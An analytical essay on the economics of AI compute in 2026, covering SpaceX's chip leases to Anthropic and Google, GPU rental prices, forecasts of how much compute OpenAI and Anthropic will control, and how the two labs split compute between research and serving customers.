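Anthropic then rented more compute from SpaceX. Its October prospectus describes several agreements, signed or amended since May, at about two and a half times the original rent. The main terms come from the companies' filings, as quoted in two issues of a financial newsletter, *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

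| | Anthropic, June terms | Google | Anthropic, October terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent at full delivery | $1.25 billion | $920 million | about $3.1 billion |
| Full rent begins | July 2026 | October 2026 | December 2026 (expected) |
| Lease ends | May 2029 | June 2029 | during 2029 |
| Total over the full term | about $45 billion | about $30 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| Either side can give 90 days' notice | after three months | after December 2026 | after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another |

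The guaranteed payments are much smaller than the totals. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Google had committed to at most six months' rent, or $5.5 billion. If Anthropic gives notice as soon as it can, it owes at most six months' rent from December, or less than $19 billion of the $120.5 billion.

Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had requested the short notice period because it "might need it back" if compute became very scarce. SpaceX also told US regulators that it could easily find other customers for the chips. Anthropic could therefore lose a large part of its compute within about three months of SpaceX deciding to take it back, although the October terms postponed the earliest date to April 2027.

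The leases were meant to provide chips quickly, and they did. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that SpaceX's AI revenue, which includes these leases, rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion that quarter.

Anthropic paid more to get compute quickly. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute that quarter, about half its compute bill. According to its amended prospectus, this compute cost "significantly more" than similar capacity on multi-year contracts. Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter, which contributed to an operating loss of $567 million. It plans to replace the short-term compute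 with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available.

### What chips rented for in 2026

Google's rent works out to

$920,000,000 ÷ 110,000 GPUs ÷ 730 hours = $11.46 per GPU-hour

Dwarkesh Patel used the rounder figure of $900 million a month, which gives $11.21. He said this was about twice the spot price for the same mix of Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips. The spot price is what a customer pays for immediate use without a long commitment. A frontier lab can't easily use spot capacity, because it needs thousands of chips in one place and has to protect its models and its customers' data. Few owners can offer that at short notice, and those few charge more for it.

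On the June terms, Anthropic paid much less per chip than Google, about $5.27 an hour, but many of its chips were older. Epoch AI counts Colossus 1 as roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the other 105,000 GPUs were Blackwell chips like Google's, each worth about 2.5 H100s, Anthropic paid $3.04 per H100-equivalent-hour and Google paid $4.58, about 50% more for the same computing speed.

Google's lease looks even more expensive per gigawatt. Google pays $11 billion a year for what Cape Fear Advisors estimated at a fifth of a gigawatt, or $55 billion per gigawatt per year. Dwarkesh Patel's figure in the August interview was $40 billion. At these rates, rent would cover the roughly $50 billion cost of a gigawatt in 11 to 15 months.

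Prices for different chips and contract lengths moved at different times:

| Period | Chip and type of rental | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | $1.70 |
| February 2026 | H100, spot | about $1.35 |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | $2.35 |
| Mid-2026 | H100, spot | about $1.90 |
| Mid-2026 | GB200 and GB300, spot | about $5.60 |
| October 2026 | GB200 and GB300, Google's lease | $11.46 |
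| Late 2026 | Blackwell, small clusters at SpaceX | $10–12, down from about $15 |

The spot prices are rough because they come from remarks by Dwarkesh Patel. He said that spot prices had risen more than 40% since February, that $250,000 a year was 15 times the H100's spot price, and that Google was paying about double.

Rents rose through the first half of the year, but the latest reports are mixed. Multi-year rents for some advanced Nvidia chips recently fell sharply, partly because the buildings meant to house them were delayed. But *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reported at the end of November that Musk said Google wanted to rent more, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Both reports could be accurate, since a chip with no building to go in is worth far less than one already running in a large, secure cluster.

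### A forecast that two labs will use most of the world's compute

Dylan Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will keep outbidding everyone else because they earn more from each megawatt. Almost anyone can cover a rent of $10–15 million per megawatt. His example is a small company that rents a rack of Nvidia chips, downloads the free Kimi model from China and sells access to it through an online marketplace. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, so it can pay a rent that would bankrupt the small company.

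He expected the labs' share of new compute to keep rising, and they had already contracted for much of the compute they would take in 2027. If the trend continued, they would control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. Dwarkesh Patel projected that if the labs' compute kept tripling each year, they would have more than 100 GW between them by then. Dylan Patel thought that would be difficult, since they would have to take 70–80% of the new compute in 2028.

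| Year | New compute worldwide | Share going to the two labs | Their gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | 30% | 9 GW |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 40–50% | 20–25 GW |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 70–80% | 49–56 GW |

Together with the 3.3 GW they had at the start of 2026, this would give the labs 81–93 GW, roughly half of the world's total in watts. Their share of computing speed would be somewhat higher because a larger proportion of their chips would be new. If each watt installed from 2026 onward does four times as much work as an older one, the labs would have about 55% of the world's computing speed at the middle of these ranges.

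The forecast depends heavily on 2028. Two labs that never take more than half of a year's new compute can't end up with more than half of the total. Since they take less than half in 2026 and at most half in 2027, they would need about 65% of what the world adds in 2028 to pass the halfway mark. That is a large jump, and no signed contracts yet show it will happen.

Dylan Patel attached two conditions to it. The labs would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to draw chips away from other users, and be free to sell their best models. In August he complained that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and was holding back its Astra model, and that Anthropic had not released its strongest model either. While a lab holds back its best models, competitors' products get closer to what it sells, its revenue per megawatt stops rising, and it can't bid as much for chips. OpenAI released GPT-6.2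 Astra in mid-November, so this constraint has probably eased since then, though governments could tighten it again.

Epoch AI's simple projection gives 47% at the end of 2028, close to Dylan Patel's forecast. But it also assumes that the labs keep growing faster than the industry, so the agreement isn't evidence that they can.

### Could compute become ten times more expensive?

Dwarkesh Patel reasoned that if Anthropic's revenue grows tenfold in a year while its compute triples, each unit of compute has to earn 3.3 times as much. He thought the margin on serving Anthropic's Fable model was probably above 80%, so compute took less than 20% of the revenue. If compute rents stayed the same, that share would fall to 6% and the margin would rise to 94%, which he found hard to believe. Rents would have to rise 3.3-fold to keep the margin at 80%.

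This part of the argument therefore implies a threefold rise in rents, not a tenfold one. The premise also looks weaker than it did in mid-2026, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, less than the $6.8 billion rise in the second.

The larger increase in rents comes from comparing chips with workers. Dwarkesh Patel argued that an H100 should rent for more than $250,000 a year, or about $28 an hour, if a model running on it could fully replace a software engineer. No such model existed when he wrote, so he was predicting how better AI would affect rents.

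#### Why high rents would favor the best model

He added that expensive compute would help whichever lab has the best model. Economists call this the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same cost to a good product and a poor one makes the good one cheaper relative to the poor one. Suppose a job takes an hour of compute on either model, and the leading lab charges $6 on top of the compute cost while a weaker competitor charges $2. If compute costs $2 an hour, customers pay $8 for the better model and $4 for the weaker one, so the better model costs twice as much. If compute costs $20 an hour, they pay $26 or $22, a difference of only 18%.

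A better model may also need less compute for the same job. If the weaker model takes two hours and the better one takes one, a rise in compute from $2 to $20 an hour raises the weaker model's price for the job from $6 to $42 and the better model's from $8 to $26. The weaker model goes from being $2 cheaper to $16 more expensive. High rents could therefore widen the leading lab's revenue lead and make it harder for a newcomer to afford chips. Dwarkesh Patel expected such rents to price out uses like generating short videos.

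#### Falling wages and free models

One objection is that millions of artificial engineers would drive down engineers' pay, and with it the value of the chips. Dwarkesh Patel replied that economists generally don't find that skilled immigration lowers wages in the long run, because new workers also create new work. He admitted that a large and sudden enough increase in workers might be different.

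The chip's value depends heavily on the size of the increase. If doubling the number of engineers halves their pay, an H100 that does one engineer's work is worth $125,000 a year, still more than seven times the mid-2026 spot price. If the number of engineers rises tenfold and pay falls in proportion, the chip is worth $25,000 a year, only one and a half times the spot price. The world had 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that number triples each year, so a tenfold increase in engineers would be plausible if most chips did this work. New uses for software would reduce the fall in pay, but probably not prevent it.

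A reader replied to the post that software is unusual because a model can do the whole job inside a computer. AI can speed up drug design, but a new drug still needs human trials, so more intelligence adds less there. The reader thought an H100's value might settle at $50,000, which would still be three times the spot price.

Another reader objected that free Chinese models offer increasingly similar services for much less. This weakens the case for the labs gaining a larger share of compute more than the case for compute being expensive. If free models improve, everyone who runs them can earn more from a chip and afford a higher rent, while the labs have to cut their prices. Rents could then rise for everyone without the leading labs gaining any share. The labs' ability to outbid other users depends on how much more they earn per megawatt, and a good free model reduces that difference.

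#### The precedent of the metals bet

Dwarkesh Patel also raised a historical objection to his own view. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of metals would rise in price over the next decade. Ehrlich lost, because high prices had encouraged people to find more metal and use less of it. Many predictions of scarcity have failed in the same way, although Ehrlich would have won in some other decades.

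He replied that compute is different because its supply responds more slowly and it has fewer substitutes. This is convincing for 2027, because new fabs and lithography tools take years. It is less convincing for 2030, since ASML was already raising its plans in 2026 and developers can also save compute by making models more efficient. He accepted that compute would eventually become cheap again. The evidence so far better supports a twofold or threefold rise over the next couple of years than a tenfold one, unless AI that can replace whole jobs arrives before the new fabs do.

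### Owners that can refuse to sell

A company that owns chips should rent them out when

rent > what its own use would earn + the harm from helping a competitor

Accepting Anthropic's offer was an easy decision for SpaceX in May. Anthropic offered $15 billion a year for part of SpaceX's chips, while Grok earned less than $1 billion a year in total. Grok was also so far behind that SpaceX could expect to lose few customers by helping Anthropic.

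Google rents TPUs to Anthropic, but it also competes with Anthropic through Gemini, and it was paying $40–55 million per megawatt for SpaceX's GPUs. A company paying that much for chips wouldn't normally let its own uncommitted chips go for less, so Anthropic would have to offer at least as much. That price is close to or above the most Anthropic has ever earned per megawatt, which would leave Anthropic little or no profit. Google may have paid so much only to get through a temporary shortage, in which case it might later accept less.

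Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and ads that its users see. Outside estimates from mid-2025 put this work at about half of Meta's compute, and the company has since shifted more compute to its AI lab. An outside lab would have to offer more rent than the chips are worth to Meta in either use. Meta doesn't need the rent, because advertising covers its costs. In late 2025 it was also a rival bidder, renting extra capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

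Amazon and Microsoft are more likely to sell, since renting out computers is a large part of their business. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reported, and could learn about its plans from the compute it orders. All three own shares in Anthropic, which makes them more willing to help it. An owner with a 10% stake gets only a tenth of Anthropic's extra profit, though, so a small stake wouldn't make up for losing an important market to Anthropic.

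The five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which left 29% for everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic were using 15–20% of the operating total at that time, mostly rented from cloud companies. If the hyperscalers had refused to rent them additional chips and the two labs had taken every chip belonging to anyone else, they would have reached 49% at most. The labs can exceed this limit only if new owners such as SpaceX build a larger share of the total or if the labs secure more chips themselves.

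Anthropic has begun leasing dedicated chips through a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the buildings and power. It has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years, before interest. This makes Anthropic less dependent on competitors that might keep their chips for themselves, but it must commit for much longer than it did with SpaceX and wait for the sites to open.

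## The compute used up in earning revenue

A lab has to use part of its compute to serve the customers who pay for the rest. *Inference compute* runs models for customers, and *research compute* covers experiments and training. Both use the same chips, so when a lab's total compute is fixed, it can serve more customers only by doing less research. A lab with more revenue than its rival can therefore have less compute left to develop its next model.

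### How much is left for research

Let C be a lab's total compute in gigawatts, R its yearly revenue, and m the yearly revenue it earns per gigawatt of inference compute. Serving customers takes R/m gigawatts, which leaves

research compute = C − R/m

If each gigawatt of inference earns $50 billion, a lab with 5 GW and $100 billion of revenue uses 2 GW to serve its customers, which leaves 3 GW for research. If each gigawatt earns only $25 billion, serving customers uses 4 GW and leaves 1 GW for research.

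Two labs with the same revenue lead can therefore be in very different positions. Suppose a rival also has 5 GW but earns only $50 billion:

| | Revenue | Revenue per GW of inference | Inference | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | $50 billion | $25 billion | 2 GW | 3 GW |
| Leader with higher revenue per GW | $100 billion | $50 billion | 2 GW | 3 GW |
| Leader with higher volume | $100 billion | $25 billion | 4 GW | 1 GW |

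The first leader has $50 billion more to spend than the rival and the same amount of research compute. The second has the same extra money but gave up 2 GW of research compute to earn it. If it can rent 2 GW at $13 billion per GW, replacing that compute would cost $26 billion, about half of the extra revenue.

If the next gigawatt costs k and a lab earns m per gigawatt used to serve customers, an extra dollar of revenue buys 1/k gigawatts and uses 1/m, so research compute grows only if m is greater than k. In the earlier example of a market with fixed supply, lab A's marginal cost was $18 billion per gigawatt before it doubled its budget and $32 billion afterwards. A lab earning $25 billion per gigawatt would gain research compute at the first price but lose it at the second, even if it spent all its new revenue on chips. A lab earning $50 billion per gigawatt would gain at both prices. Under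 a strict quota, every extra sale takes compute from research unless revenue per gigawatt rises.

### What revenue per megawatt measures

Published figures for revenue per megawatt (or per gigawatt, which is the same number in billions instead of millions) use two different denominators. Some divide revenue by inference compute, which gives m. Others divide it by the whole fleet, which gives m multiplied by the share of the fleet that serves customers.

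| Figure | Revenue per MW | Compute it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.5 million | Whole fleet |
| Leading labs, August 2026 | $30–40 million | Inference only |
| Anthropic's peak | $50 million | Inference only |
| Forecast for the end of 2027 | $70–80 million | Unclear |

All but the first come from Dylan Patel, who didn't say whether they cover inference compute or the whole fleet. But he described the $50 million as the return on spending on inference capacity, and he discussed the $30–40 million alongside the 40% of compute that labs allocate to inference. He called the 2027 forecast "blended across the company", which sounds like the whole fleet. With 40% of compute on inference, that would mean $175–200 million per megawatt of inference, about twice the $100 million he said the labs were heading toward. He may have meant an average across a lab's products.

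In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and Anthropic's was $17 billion. If each lab's whole fleet averaged about 3.7 GW, Anthropic earned roughly $18 billion per gigawatt at an annual rate and OpenAI roughly $11 billion. If both used 40% of their compute for customers, Anthropic earned about $46 billion a year per gigawatt of inference and OpenAI about $27 billion, close to the two values in the example above.

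The 40% is a guess for both labs, though. If OpenAI used only 24% of its fleet for customers, it would earn as much per inference gigawatt as Anthropic. Low revenue per gigawatt across the whole fleet can therefore mean that a lab charges little, serves many people for free, or does a lot of research.

More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). Dylan Patel counts the chips on which Amazon serves Anthropic's models as Anthropic's compute. Counting the revenue but leaving out those chips overstates revenue per unit of compute.

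### How labs divide their compute

The best public evidence on the split is about spending. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending for 2024 and later did the same for Anthropic and two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| | Research and training | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
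| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The Chinese figures come from audited-style listing documents, and those for OpenAI and Anthropic come from press reports. OpenAI's figures are based on documents it showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the final quarter of that year. They also exclude what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI calculated Anthropic's inference spending from a reported gross margin of 40%.

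Dylan Patel put the 2026 split of compute at 60% for research and training and 40% for inference. He divided the 60% into 50% for trying out ideas and 10% for building the models that the lab releases. He said the main training run for Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 MW for about two months, at a time when the lab had close to 2 GW. This roughly agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research spending went to the final training runs of released models. A lab that is short of research compute can therefore still train its next model, but it has to test fewer ideas first.

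#### Is the research share rising or falling?

Dwarkesh Patel thought labs had been shifting compute toward serving customers. He cited Epoch AI's figure that OpenAI used about a quarter of its compute this way in 2024 and, without giving a source, put the share in mid-2026 at close to 50% or higher. He thought labs would rather avoid this, because a lab that uses most of its compute for inference is in effect admitting that better models aren't worth the investment.

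Dylan Patel said in August that the research share of Anthropic's compute had risen over the previous three months. He reasoned that Anthropic was adding more compute every month while its monthly revenue gains had leveled off, so more of each new megawatt must be going to research. He called this self-evident, but the conclusion follows only if revenue per gigawatt of inference held steady. If that figure fell, the same revenue would tie up more chips.

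Anthropic's third-quarter accounts allow a partial test of Dylan Patel's argument. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts had reduced revenue by about $600 million, so at the old prices revenue would have risen 52%. Spending on compute rose 77%, from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion. If capacity also grew 77% and revenue per gigawatt stayed the same, the share of capacity used for inference would have fallen from 40% to 33%, as his argument implies.

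But $5 billion of that spending went on short-term compute, which is more expensive. If it cost twice as much as compute on long contracts, and Anthropic had none in the second quarter, then capacity grew only 32% and the inference share rose to 44%. The two effects cancel if short-term compute cost about one and a half times as much. Anthropic probably had some short-term compute in the second quarter too, because its first SpaceX leases began in May, and that would make the growth in capacity larger. The accounts are consistent with either view.

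The evidence for a shift toward research is somewhat stronger for the autumn. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, or 23%. Anthropic's compute grew about 25% a quarter on average over the year, so the inference share may have stopped rising. Any such shift may not have been deliberate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic's models had a weak third quarter compared with its rivals', and a lab that wins fewer customers than it planned for also ends up with more chips for research.

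The two Patels also describe different periods, so the inference share could have risen between 2024 and early 2026 and then dipped for a few months. The evidence for the longer rise is stronger, although it compares OpenAI in one year with Anthropic in the next.

Monthly figures for the gigawatts serving customers would settle the question, and the share of compute costs that goes to serving customers would nearly settle it. Anthropic's prospectus gives neither. Sacra points out that Anthropic's compute expense covers more than serving customers, so it can't be used to calculate a gross margin. Strauss and O'Reilly found no figures for how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process and labs bill for) Anthropic served, what each token cost, or how much of its contracted capacity was in use. They want US regulators to require such figures from every frontier lab.

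#### Which way the split might go

Dylan Patel expects the share of compute used for research to keep growing, because a lab that earns more per megawatt can pay its bills with fewer chips. Dwarkesh Patel asked him how a listed company would justify this to shareholders. If a lab has 20 GW and could earn $100 billion a year per gigawatt, moving another 10% of its compute to research means giving up $200 billion a year. Dylan Patel replied that executives and boards would still prefer to build more capable AI because they expect it to earn more later.

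Anthropic has at least prepared its investors for that answer. In Mowshowitz's reading, its prospectus presents using AI to improve AI as the core of the business plan and warns that the company will lose to rivals if it fails at this. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, likewise has the leading lab focus on automated research and use only about a fifth of its compute for outside customers.

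An older argument suggests that labs should divide their spending roughly equally between training and inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* notes that a developer can improve a model's answers either by training it more or by letting it compute for longer on each question. A lab that spent far more on one than on the other could usually get the same quality for less by shifting some of the money. This applies to training the models that customers use, which was a small part of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. It does little to show how much a lab should spend on experiments.

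The categories are also getting harder to separate. Training now involves running models to generate practice attempts, and researchers use the lab's own models for their work. OpenAI gives its staff the same Ultrafast mode it sells to customers, according to Dylan Patel. These uses are inference but bring in no revenue, so they belong with research in the formula.

### How labs rationed their own customers

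In 2026 the labs, whose own supply of chips was rationed, rationed their customers' use of AI. Anthropic began metering use more strictly between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, Tech Brew reported in April. OpenAI set daily limits for ChatGPT Plus subscribers to prevent very long sessions, and introduced a $100-a-month plan between Plus and its $200 plan. Google had already limited free access to Gemini 3 after demand jumped in November 2025.

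Limits at peak hours save more chips than their short duration suggests. Suppose customers want 3 GW during those 30 hours a week and 2 GW the rest of the time. A lab that serves them all can use the third gigawatt for research 82% of the week, but has to interrupt that work every weekday morning. If it caps customer use at 2 GW, it can use the third gigawatt for research all week, and some customers will come back in the afternoon. Labs can also schedule research around customer demand, as Anthropic does with training, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

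Capping subscribers' usage costs a lab little revenue at first, because they pay the same fee for less use, so revenue per gigawatt rises. But the lab loses a sale each time it turns away a request from a customer who pays by the token. These customers brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which limited how much compute it could save by capping subscribers' usage.

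Rationing can also drive customers away. When Anthropic capped peak use, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Tech Brew reported that some business customers had left Anthropic because of frequent outages. A lab with spare inference compute can win customers from a rival that is short of it, which is one way ordering more compute early can bring in revenue.

OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, partly to free compute. Closing a product makes sense when its chips would earn more elsewhere or be more valuable for research. For example, if a product uses 0.2 GW and earns $1 billion a year, moving its chips to customers who pay $25 billion per gigawatt per year would bring in $5 billion instead.

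### Cheaper inference as extra supply

A lab can also free chips by serving each customer with less compute, for example through better software or a more efficient model. Suppose the lab with $100 billion of revenue and 4 GW of inference doubles the tokens it gets from each gigawatt. If prices and demand stay the same, it needs only 2 GW for its customers. The other 2 GW are as useful for research as 2 GW of newly rented chips, which would cost $20–30 billion a year and might not be available.

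The gain is largest for a lab that uses many chips to serve its customers. A lab with the same revenue but only 2 GW of inference would free 1 GW. If every lab adopts the same improvement, those with the least efficient businesses gain the most research compute. An improvement that one lab keeps secret adds to that lab's lead.

Competition may force the lab to pass the saving on to customers. If it halves its prices and customers use twice as many tokens, revenue stays at $100 billion and all 4 GW remain in use. If they use three times as many, revenue rises to $150 billion, but serving them takes 6 GW, more than the lab has. Axios described this pattern across the industry, where computing was getting cheaper but use was growing so much faster that total spending kept rising.

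OpenAI's recent growth may be an example. Its revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, helped by new models and what The Straits Times called aggressive price cuts. If its cost per token fell as fast as its prices, revenue per gigawatt stayed the same and OpenAI needed nearly 50% more inference compute. The increase would have been smaller only if costs fell faster than prices.

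## Revenue and compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's revenue was about a sixth of OpenAI's at the end of 2024 but larger than OpenAI's by mid-2026, so comparing the two labs can help test whether a revenue lead becomes a compute lead. The table shows each lab's working compute and its run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a recent month or so scaled up to a full year. Each ratio is Anthropic's figure divided by OpenAI's.

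| Date | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue | Revenue ratio | OpenAI compute | Anthropic compute | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about $6 billion | $1 billion | 0.17 | 0.6 GW | about 0.3 GW | 0.54 |
| Summer 2025 | $13 billion | $4 billion | 0.3 | | | |
| End of 2025 | $21 billion | $9 billion | 0.43 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 0.74 |
| February 2026 | over $25 billion | under $15 billion | under 0.6 | | | |
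| May 2026 | $25–40 billion | $47 billion | 1.2–1.9 | | | |
| End of July 2026 | over $40 billion | over $65 billion | 1.6 | | | |
| End of October 2026 | about $50 billion | $81 billion | 1.6 | | | |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | | | | 5–6 GW | 5–6 GW | 0.8–1.2 |

Much of the revenue series comes from *An update on AI's most important number*, by You and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI. They put the labs' combined run rate at $30 billion at the end of 2025, more than four times the level a year earlier. Subtracting Anthropic's share from that earlier level leaves about $6 billion for OpenAI at the end of 2024. Anthropic's figure for July 2025 comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, the May 2026 figure from Fortune (2026), and the July 2026 figure from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). OpenAI's range for May is just the interval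 between its February and July figures.

Anthropic's latest run rate, $81 billion as of October 31, comes from its own filing. The company annualizes 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, and nobody outside has verified the figure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). In the same filing, Anthropic warns that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. The table therefore also uses this figure for the end of October.

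The compute figures up to 2025 come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its own capacity, but Epoch AI had to estimate Anthropic's at the end of 2024 from the lab's spending alone. It estimated that Anthropic had 209,000 H100-equivalents, compared with OpenAI's 384,000. Anthropic's capacity would then be about 0.3 GW if both fleets did the same work per watt.

### How far compute followed revenue

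Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's by May 2026 at the latest, and its compute is forecast to roughly match OpenAI's by the end of the year. If those forecasts hold, Anthropic will have caught up in compute about eight months after it caught up in revenue.

During 2026, however, the revenue ratio rose nearly fourfold, from 0.43 to 1.6, while the compute ratio rose by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.6. Each 1% rise in Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's therefore came with only a 0.1–0.4% rise in its relative compute. The 2025 figures give a similar result, about 0.2–0.3%.

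Anthropic converted less of its revenue into compute than OpenAI did, mainly because it spent a smaller share of that revenue on compute. Anthropic's compute spending fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Its revenue for the year will probably be no more than about $36 billion, given its $10 billion third quarter and current run rate, so it is spending around $1.40 on compute per dollar of revenue. Anthropic's 2026 revenue should be about one and a half times OpenAI's, and its compute spending around 60% of OpenAI's.

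| | OpenAI's compute spending | Anthropic's compute spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion | 0.37 |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 0.42 |
| 2026 | $50 billion (plan) | $29–33 billion (estimate) | 0.58–0.66 |

The estimate of Anthropic's 2026 spending adds $10–14 billion for the fourth quarter to the $18.8 billion it spent in the first nine months. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year, so the gap between the two companies is closing.

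These totals give a rough spending elasticity of compute. Between 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's spending tripled and its capacity in gigawatts grew by a factor of 2.6 to 3.2. Anthropic's spending grew by a factor of 4.3 to 4.9 and its capacity by a factor of 3.6 to 4.3. At both labs, each 1% of extra spending came with 0.8–1% more capacity. But the world's supply of compute grew quickly that year, and if it had been fixed, the labs would have gotten much less for the same spending.

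Comparing the two labs with each other removes the growth in supply that they shared. Anthropic's spending relative to OpenAI's rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and its relative compute rose by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6, which implies an elasticity of compute with respect to spending of 0.3 to 1.5. The elasticity would be 1 if all buyers paid the same price, and strict quotas would push it toward zero. The range is therefore evidence against strict quotas on all compute, but it is too wide to support much more than that.

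### Why the revenue lead is smaller than it looks

The two labs count sales through cloud companies differently. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Anthropic books the whole sale as revenue and treats Amazon's cut as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only its 20% share of what Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models. OpenAI stopped receiving that share after it renegotiated with Microsoft in April 2026.

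This difference caused the confusion over OpenAI's revenue in September, when many outlets reported a run rate of $70 billion. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, then explained that someone had adjusted the figure upward to count partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. Accounting explains both OpenAI's growth to $70 billion and its apparent fall to $50 billion.

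The $70 billion is still useful, because it allows a comparison with both labs on Anthropic's method:

81 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.16

A comparison on OpenAI's method gives nearly the same answer. In early 2026 OpenAI estimated that its own accounting rules would cut Anthropic's $30 billion run rate by $8 billion. The same proportional cut would reduce $81 billion to about $59 billion:

59 ÷ 50 = 1.18

OpenAI had a motive to make that cut look large, and the share of Anthropic's sales that goes through clouds may have changed since. But the two methods agree well enough to suggest that Anthropic's real revenue in late 2026 is about 1.2 times OpenAI's, not 1.6 times. If the labs have roughly equal compute, this leaves a much smaller gap between revenue and compute to explain. The correction has little effect on the elasticities above, because a similar cut at both dates lowers the revenue ratio without changing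 how fast it grew.

### Why the compute figures are uncertain

**Chips that a cloud runs for a lab.** Epoch AI's total for Anthropic includes the chips on which Amazon and Google serve Claude, because Anthropic pays for them. These chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. OpenAI's total probably leaves out the chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models, which might add as much as 25% to it. Counting such chips for both labs lowers the compute ratio at the end of 2025 from 0.74 to about 0.6, while excluding them for both lowers it to about 0.66. Epoch AI suggested in an earlier newsletter adding a quarter to both labs' totals, but according to the September documentation, Anthropic's total already includes these chips.

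The 1.4 GW figure for Anthropic is OpenAI's estimate, from a memo to its investors. Epoch AI used it to estimate Anthropic's compute at 0.84 to 1.72 million H100-equivalents, a range that overlaps with OpenAI's 1.25 to 2.19 million. The best independent check is an Amazon campus in Indiana, where Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere, so a total above one million is plausible.

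In 2025 Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute but supposedly had 74% as much capacity. Epoch AI suggested that Anthropic had added much of its capacity late in the year, or that Google's and Amazon's chips are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. There is a similar gap in 2026, when Anthropic again added much of its compute late in the year. If spending is a better guide than the capacity estimates, Anthropic is still well behind OpenAI.

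Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI's disclosed gigawatts refer to the computing equipment alone. For a new campus in Louisiana that Anthropic will use, Parekh gives 330 MW of total power and 245 MW of usable compute. Confusing total power with usable compute would produce an error of about a third, roughly as large as the gap between the labs at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI starts from what the labs disclose and spend, while Dylan Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, relies more on tracking the supply chain. Patel said Anthropic had close to 2 GW when it trained Mythos, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Some of the difference could be growth in early 2026. Forecasts for the end of 2026 differ enough to change which lab is ahead. Epoch AI has no formal forecast but cites outside ones of 5–6 GW for each lab. Patel estimates that the two labs would take 30% of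 the year's new compute, which puts them at about 12 GW together, the top of that range for each. The newsletter *Measured AI*, which Parekh cites, puts Anthropic at 5 GW.

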